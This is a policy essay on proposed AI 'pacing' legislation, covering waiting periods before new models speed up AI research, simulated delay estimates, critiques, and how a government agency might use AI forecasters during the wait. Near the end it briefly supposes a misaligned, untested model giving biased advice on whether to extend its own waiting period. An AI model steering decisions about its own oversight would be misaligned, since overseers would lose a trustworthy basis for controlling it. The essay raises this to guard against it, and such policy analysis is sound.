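*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation to slow AI down. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside them. To limit the pace of development, it would also make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend it. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment.

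Amodei does not want to stop AI development, because he thinks that stopping would deprive people of great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He believes companies can build AI safely if they have enough time. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used that time to improve alignment.

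The waiting period would probably cause a much shorter delay than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated it using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During the wait, companies would continue their research with the last model they had cleared, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

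Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and top-expert AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. Lifland is at the AI Futures Project and used its modelling too, so the agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that either is right.

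A delay of this size would help the ministry but would not be enough on its own. If top-expert AI arrived in July 2027 with no delay, the ministry's safeguard would be seven months late. The delay would reduce that to between two and three and a half months. If early preparation also saved the five months described above, the safeguard would be ready in time.

Lifland calls the waiting period promising but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. In the meantime, he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that block a model when its safeguards are inadequate for its abilities.

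Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects mainly that the 14-day wait is too short. He compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing to 85. Even if superintelligence were six generations of Claude away, six such waits would total only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains more broadly that Anthropic's attempt to set an example on safety also involves racing to superintelligence and draws other companies into that race.

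These objections better support a longer wait than no wait at all. A longer wait would also require evaluators to verify that a company is keeping a model out of its research, and a 14-day trial could show whether they can. The objection about China is harder to answer, because a rule that binds only American companies shortens their lead each time it delays them.

### What advisers could do in 60 to 90 days

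If an institution takes eight months to adopt an AI adviser, a wait of 60 to 90 days is too short for it to do so. An agency that already has an adviser could have enough time to use it.

AI forecasters would be best suited to predicting the results of the safety tests run during the wait. They do best on questions that resolve within a few months, and these would resolve within weeks. Before testing began, the agency could ask whether testers would find a general way round the model's safeguards within 30 days, or whether the model would complete a particular simulated attack. A hundred such forecasts would cost about $140 at 2025 rates for good Metaculus bots. If the model did much better than expected, the agency would have a reason to extend the wait while it found out why.

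These questions would be harder than their short deadlines suggest. The adviser would have no market price to start from, and much of the relevant information would be confidential. The agency would also want to know what would happen if it extended the wait, and AI is still weak at causal questions like that. An adviser could still help by listing what the tests had not covered and which safeguards could be ready before the model's release. It could also draft inspection terms for an agreement with other countries.

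*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage. During the waiting period, the agency would normally have to take its advice from an older model.

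Amodei's version forbids only one use of the new model, which is improving future ones. A ministry could therefore use the best available model for advice for two or three months before the same model began to speed up AI research, much as Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that could use it to fix their software. This would put advice ahead of a danger even when one model provides both. But officials would be relying on a system that nobody had finished testing, and if it was misaligned, they should trust its advice on whether to extend the wait least of all.

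The agency could reduce this risk by leaving that decision to people and older models and using the new model for work that others can check, such as finding flaws in hospital software. It would also repeat the exercise with every new generation of models, so it could use each adviser's forecasts from one wait to decide how much to rely on that adviser in the next.
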